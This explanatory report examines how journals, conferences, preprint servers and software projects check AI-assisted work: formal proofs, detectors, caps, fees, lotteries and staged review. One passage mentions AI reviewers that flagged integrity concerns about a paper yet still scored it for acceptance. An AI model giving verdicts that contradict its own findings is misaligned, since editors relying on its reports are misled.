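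In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no answers satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, and with 100 there are about 10^30. Faster methods than trying every combination have existed for decades, but the hypothesis said that there is a limit to how much faster they can get. Formally, it said that for some number δ above 0, no program can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2^(δn) steps. The refutation shows that for every δ above 0, some program can.

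Fortnow explained that many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed this hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and have now lost that support. The proof's correctness therefore mattered a great deal, and Lean let mathematicians check it without reconstructing every step.

They still had to read what Lean had proved. Suppose an author wants to prove that a program solves 3-SAT quickly, but the formal statement only requires the program to answer yes quickly when a puzzle has a solution. A program that always answers yes satisfies that statement. Lean would correctly accept the proof because the statement is true, but it isn't what the author meant because it leaves out puzzles without a solution.

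The order of the words can matter as much. "One program solves puzzles of every size quickly" is a deep claim, but "For every size, some program solves the puzzles quickly" can be trivial. The second statement doesn't limit how long a program is, so each program could contain a huge table of answers for its own size.

Familiar symbols can also have unexpected meanings. Lean accepts this line:

```
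example : 3 - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

By default, Lean treats numerals as natural numbers, which can't be negative, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero instead. An author who forgets this could prove a theorem about the wrong quantity.

A reviewer of a formal proof therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, and confirm that the author hasn't added extra assumptions or left a gap. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. Lean has a placeholder for unfinished steps and a command that lists everything a theorem assumes. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People can follow those proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so the proofs also confirm that the formal statement meant what was intended.

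Formal proofs used to take experts so long to write that few journals could have demanded them. AI is removing that obstacle, but formal proof works only for claims that follow from definitions. It can't show that a hospital treated 400 patients, that a court decided a case or that a theorem is interesting.

### Asking who wrote it

Disclosure rules and AI detectors are meant to establish whether AI wrote a text. Even when they are accurate, the editor still doesn't know whether the text is correct.

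Suppose a journal receives 900 sound papers and 100 unsound ones, and AI wrote 50% of the sound ones and 70% of the unsound ones. If the journal used a perfect AI detector to reject every AI-written paper, it would reject 70 unsound papers and 450 sound ones, and the unsound share of the remaining papers would fall from 10% to 6.3%. If AI had written the same proportion of both kinds, the unsound share would stay at 10%.

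Real rules are also hard to enforce. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, far more reviewers admitted in a survey to breaking the ban on AI than the organisers' system caught. Comparing the two figures suggests that the system missed more than nine in ten violations, although the survey counted reviewers rather than reviews. The survey was anonymous, so people had little reason to confess to something they hadn't done.

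ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of AI, but it hasn't reported how many disclosed it. It enforced its AI policies mainly by looking for AI-generated reviews and fabricated references, though looking for fabricated references checks accuracy rather than AI use. It also ran a detector on the submissions and told area chairs which ones contained a lot of AI text.

A detector's settings strongly affect what it flags, as the Stanford study of legal complaints found. ICLR reduced the risk of false accusations by alerting area chairs to a review only when two detectors flagged it. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, one alone would flag about 760 out of 76,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same human review in only about eight cases. But if each caught 90% of AI reviews, both would flag only 81%. Real detectors probably make some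 of the same mistakes, so requiring agreement would prevent fewer false accusations than this example suggests.

Disclosure could still help indirectly, because a journal has to know that AI ran the research before it can ask for the logs. But asking for logs gives authors who don't want to share them a reason not to disclose the AI's role.

### Do the useful checks have anything in common?

One possible generalisation is that a check works when it is specific, someone is responsible for it, it compares the work with an outside record, and the decision must follow its result. The table shows how well the checks fit this pattern.

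| Check | Specific? | Somebody's job? | Outside record? | Binding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference screening at ACL and ICLR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conferences rejected the affected papers |
| Outsiders' audit of NeurIPS | Yes | No | Yes | No | Found fabrications after acceptance |
| Registration data sheets | Yes | No | Yes | No | No detectable effect |
| Emails about ten details | Yes | Partly | No | No | No detectable effect |
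| One expert checking eight details | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | More complete papers |
| Dedicated discrepancy reviewers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Effect unknown |
| AI audits with logs and code | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not tested | Found many more faults |
| Disclosure rules | No | Partly | No | Rarely | No evidence that they expose errors |

The strongest check in the table meets all four conditions, and the two checks that failed their trials meet only one or two. But several cases don't fit this pattern.

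Blanco's expert made papers more complete without consulting any outside record, because readers can see from the paper itself that a detail is missing. Ordinary reviewers at ACL found many fabricated references, although nobody was specifically assigned to look for them. General checks can work too. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's experiment caught most of the planted errors without being told which kinds to look for.

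The four conditions also don't guarantee success. Ontario's certificate for legal arguments names one duty and one responsible person, a judge can compare the citations with real cases, and a false certificate can bring a penalty. Lawyers there have still filed invented cases. The person responsible for checking saves time by skipping it, whereas the conferences had their own organisers do the checking. Who does the checking may therefore matter more than whether the rules assign it to somebody.

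Software tests are specific and automatic, and a project can refuse any change that fails them. Yet in METR's study, a little under half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were unfit to merge. A specific check finds the errors somebody anticipated, and submitters can learn which errors it misses.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that it matters whether a check's result is binding. The claim is plausible, because some AI reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score good enough for acceptance. In the model by Liu, Wang and colleagues, audits change what authors do because the auditors' verdict decides whether the paper is accepted. But no experiment has compared a binding check with the same check used only as advice.

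A new trial could build on the registration trial. Journals would randomly assign papers to three groups. In the first, reviewers would get the data sheet. In the second, a dedicated reviewer would compare the paper with its registration and send comments to the authors. The third group would also have a dedicated reviewer, but the editor couldn't accept the paper until the authors had corrected or explained every discrepancy. Assessors would count an explained change as a success. If 40% of papers in one group succeeded and 55% in another, the trial would need about 170 published papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Jones and colleagues had about that many in their whole study.

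## What do caps, fees and reputation filters do?

Nearly all the checks that found errors took people's time, and reviewers and maintainers have little to spare. Many institutions have instead limited who may submit work, or how often. These limits can help indirectly, by leaving reviewers more time for each submission and making careless work less rewarding, but they don't detect errors, and they keep out some sound work.

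### Limits on the number of submissions

The careless author in the earlier example spends 10 hours on each paper and gets 10% accepted. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that author could submit 200 papers and expect 20 acceptances, while the careful author could submit 20 and expect six. If a cap limited each author to 20 papers, the careless author could expect only two acceptances and would do better to spend the spare time checking.

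A cap has this effect only if it's low enough to limit what authors submit and they can't avoid it, for example by sending their other papers elsewhere. Since September 2025, the National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator. The agency said in its notice that AI tools had let some investigators submit more than 40 in one round. No published study appears to show how the cap has affected the number or quality of applications.

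The caps at AI conferences are looser. ICLR 2027 allows each author up to 20 papers, a limit that fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded the year before. It also allows an author only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. This second rule affects more people, mostly newcomers. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows 12 papers per author, or three for authors who have never had a paper accepted at any of four named conferences.

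arXiv introduced a much tighter cap on 1 October 2026, of two new papers a month per submitter. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond it. In September arXiv received 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier, which led to nearly 9,000 support tickets. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

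The preprint server received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If submissions had kept growing at the average rate of the previous two years, it would have received about 41,500. The cap had no visible effect on volume, though one month is too little to judge a policy. This may be because the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

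The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have rather than how much science people do. Rejected papers also count towards the cap. A team that uses AI to work quickly and checks everything faces the same cap as one that checks nothing.

### How much do the limits save?

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulated several limits at a large AI conference that assigns three reviewers to each paper and accepts about a quarter of papers. The last column of the table is a separate calculation, which assumes that the conference uses all the time saved for extra reviews and that each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing a given major error, as in the BMJ trial.

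| Limit | Papers kept out | Best 3% of papers that are accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors | Chance that somebody notices the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91% | – | 64% |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 3.6% | 89% | 76% | 66% |
| At least one author must have a past acceptance | 9.8% | 84% | 68% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24.4% | 89% | 29% | 74% |

The two rules based on past acceptance fall mostly on the newest authors, who are only 29% of all authors in the simulation. These rules also select badly, because past acceptances depended on the same unreliable reviews. Limiting each lead author to two papers works better because authors drop the papers they think are weakest, but some of those are among the best at the conference.

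ICLR's records suggest that its rule selects better than this. In the simulation, newcomers are as able as everyone else. At the real 2026 conference, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. (A quarter of 20% would be about 980 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections that ICLR reported for the whole conference, so the two counts must cover different things.)

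Even so, if the conference desk-rejected few other papers, these rates imply that about one in twelve accepted papers came from this group. Excluding the whole group would have removed many papers that reviewers valued. Allowing one paper per author keeps most of them, but it gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified reviewer as a coauthor who did none of the work. ICLR acknowledges this risk and asks people to report such arrangements.

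A resubmission ban bars applicants based on their last result, not their overall record or how often they apply. The European Research Council, which funds research across the EU, extended its ban on reapplying after a poor score, then reversed the extension. How well a ban selects depends on the quality of the review. Grant reviewers agree fairly well about weak proposals, so a ban on the lowest scorers should do less harm than one that also covers applicants who narrowly missed funding. No published figures appear to show whether the longer ban improved the proposals.

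### Closing the door to outsiders

arXiv's October 2025 rule, which requires peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science, restricts kinds of paper instead of people. There is some reason to single out review articles, since fabricated references are more common in them than in other papers. But peer review is a weak check for this problem, because most of the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues found in preprints survived into the published versions. The rule therefore makes authors of sound reviews wait for a journal without giving readers much assurance about the references.

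Some software projects now refuse all code from outsiders. In *Stay away from my trash!* (2026), Ruiz, the head of the drawing software company tldraw, explains why the company decided to close outside pull requests automatically. Many of the AI-written changes looked good and passed the tests, and tldraw had begun merging some. But the contributors often ignored the project's instructions or disappeared before signing a required form, and some contributors had sent dozens of changes to dozens of projects.

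Other changes fixed bugs that didn't exist. Ruiz traced these to his own AI tool, which turned his hasty notes into professional-looking bug reports. When the tool misunderstood a note, it could describe an imaginary bug, and a stranger's AI would then write a fix. Nobody checked first whether the report made sense, and an outsider would have found that hard to judge.

Ruiz does not object to AI-written code, which tldraw's own team produces. He argues that outside code is now worth little because his team can write the same code easily and knows the software better. He still wants outsiders to report problems and discuss designs. If reviewing strangers' changes takes longer than writing them, as in the earlier example of small fixes, it makes sense to refuse them all even when many are good.

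GitHub, the site that hosts tldraw and many other projects, has made this easier. In February it began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from people who already have permission to change the code (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it added a milder option, a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues*, 2026). The web browser project Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests the same month (Shigeoka, *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*, 2026).

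GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that such restrictions can hit well-meaning first-time contributors hardest. It also describes less drastic responses, such as curl's decision to stop paying for reports of security flaws after a surge of AI-generated reports that each took hours to check. This removed a reward for careless reports but still let anyone send a good one. No published comparison appears to show whether projects that restrict contributions have fewer bugs, or how many future maintainers they turn away.

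### Fees and lotteries

A submission fee makes it expensive to submit many papers. A fee worth 35 hours of work per paper would give the careless and careful authors the same number of acceptances per hour, because the careless author has to submit and pay for three papers to match the careful author's chance with one.

Actual fees are far lower. Fourie notes that only 118 of the 600 highest-ranked economics journals charge a submission fee, and their median fee is $125. Posted fees are about 1% of an acceptance's estimated value to an author, so they should deter only authors who think they have less than about a 1% chance of acceptance.

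Higher fees have drawbacks. Mu (2024), in *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review*, points out that if the quality of papers is fixed, a journal can set a fee just high enough that weak papers aren't worth submitting. But if authors choose how much effort to put in, the fee also changes how hard good authors work. Fees are also easier for wealthier authors to pay, so some economists have proposed combining them with deliberate delays.

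In Mu's own model, authors pay only if they challenge a rejection. Suppose a journal accepts 60% of good papers and 20% of weak ones, and a fresh review costs 40% of what publication is worth to the author. A challenge is then worthwhile only for good papers, so the journal ends up accepting 84% of them and still only 20% of the weak ones. This depends on authors knowing whether their papers are good, and an author who hasn't checked a paper may be wrongly confident in it.

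In a grant lottery, the funder rejects proposals below a minimum standard and draws the winners at random from the rest, so better prose can't help a proposal that has already qualified. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens simulated grant lotteries by adding funding to the model of competing laboratories. The lotteries reduced false findings when only laboratories with rigorous methods could enter.

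A lottery among applications that meet a minimum standard relies mostly on that standard to screen out weak ones. In 2025, so few Marie Curie applications fell below the quality threshold that a lottery among the rest would have been almost the same as drawing from all of them. A lottery also rewards people for entering often, so it may need a cap on entries too. No published trial appears to have measured whether fees or lotteries change the share of unsound submissions.

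### Judging work by its author

If too many submissions remain, readers can sort them by the author's reputation, as the readers in Kuhle's model do when they lack time to check everything. Reputation remains useful even though a chatbot can write good prose for anyone, because it can't give an unknown author a long record of reliable work.

A name matters even more when an editor consults several referees. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, 23% of referees wanted to reject the paper under the Nobel prizewinner's name, 48% when it was anonymous and 65% under the junior author's name. If an editor accepted a paper only when neither of two independent referees wanted to reject it, the paper would be accepted 59%, 27% and 12% of the time, respectively.

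Judging a paper by its author's name may be reasonable, because authors with good records may make fewer mistakes. The experiment used only one paper, so it can't show which referees were right. But newcomers need readers to build a reputation, and they can't get them if readers choose by reputation.

Anonymous review helps, but Fourie shows that it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a journal's experts can read only a quarter of its submissions. The journal can reject the rest unread, or use an AI screen that passes 75% of good papers (those that would survive careful expert review) and 20% of bad ones. The table is calculated from the model.

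| Good papers among submissions | What happens to unread papers | Good papers among those approved | Good papers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rejected | 100% | 16% |
| 20% | Screened | 58% | 5% |
| 60% | Rejected | 100% | 53% |
| 60% | Screened | 89% | 25% |

Fourie measures the value of the journal's approval by the gap between the last two columns. Rejecting unread work produces the larger gap when fewer than about 41% of submissions are good. Above that share, it excludes so many good papers that readers learn less from approval, even though every approved paper is good. A large increase in bad papers therefore strengthens the case for rejecting unread work.

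Rejecting papers unread, rather than screening them with AI, can also make authors' names more useful to readers looking through the rejected papers. Suppose 30% of papers by established authors are good and 10% of those by newcomers. If the journal rejects papers unread, a rejected paper has a 24% chance of being good if its author is established and an 8% chance if not. With the AI screen, the chances are 9% and 2%. Choosing an established author's paper over a newcomer's therefore raises a reader's chance of finding a good one by 16 percentage points without the screen and 7 with it.

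### Reading a little of every paper

Arbuzov and colleagues propose changing how conferences use reviewers' time instead of limiting submissions. For every 1,000 papers, their staged review would work like this:

1. An AI system reads all the papers and turns back 200 that are badly written or contain basic errors of reasoning.
2. The AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, which the authors correct. It covers the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence.
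3. One author from each submission helps to rank the summaries, in sets of ten that take about an hour. Twenty people rank each summary.
4. Three reviewers read each of the top 300 papers in full and check whether the evidence supports the summary. A confirmed flaw removes the paper.
5. The conference accepts 245 papers, based on both the rankings and the full reviews.

This process takes 3,400 hours of expert time, compared with 6,000 for three full reviews of every paper. In the simulation, it accepts 95.5% of the papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under ordinary review, and 0.3% of papers from the bottom half, compared with 5%. Newcomers can submit on the same terms as everyone else, but authors whose papers don't reach the last stage get no written review.

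The improvement comes from averaging twenty judgements of each paper instead of three, which helps most if the readers' errors are independent. The main simulation assumes that a person who spends six minutes on a summary judges a paper as accurately as one who spends two hours on the whole text. Nobody has tested this assumption, but the result doesn't require it to be exactly right. With rankings three times as noisy, staged review still accepts 85.8% of papers in the top 3% to 10%.

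At the ALMA observatory in Chile, applicants for telescope time have ranked more than 8,000 of one another's short proposals in sets of ten, with results broadly similar to those of expert panels. The observatory also began hiding names when it introduced this system, so the effect of the ranking system alone isn't clear.

When a paper is unsound, it is much less safe to assume that readers' errors are independent. If an author used the wrong data, the summary may still describe an impressive result, and all twenty readers may rank the paper highly. The simulation can't reveal this problem because it defines quality as what readers agree on. In one test, Arbuzov and colleagues made readers respond to presentation as well as quality. Under ordinary review, two committees then agreed more often but accepted fewer of the papers that deserved acceptance.

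The simulation also leaves out the search for flaws in the fourth step, which is the only point at which people examine the evidence. It doesn't include people who deliberately rank competitors' papers low, or papers that AI wrote with little human effort. The AI check in the first step is supposed to stop such papers, but nobody has tested it on them.

With three reviewers for each of the 300 finalists, the chance that at least one notices a given major error is the same as under ordinary review. But the conference would have saved 2,600 hours, enough for four more full reviews of each finalist. If it used the time that way and the reviewers missed errors independently of one another, the chance would rise from 64% to 91% at the BMJ trial's detection rate.
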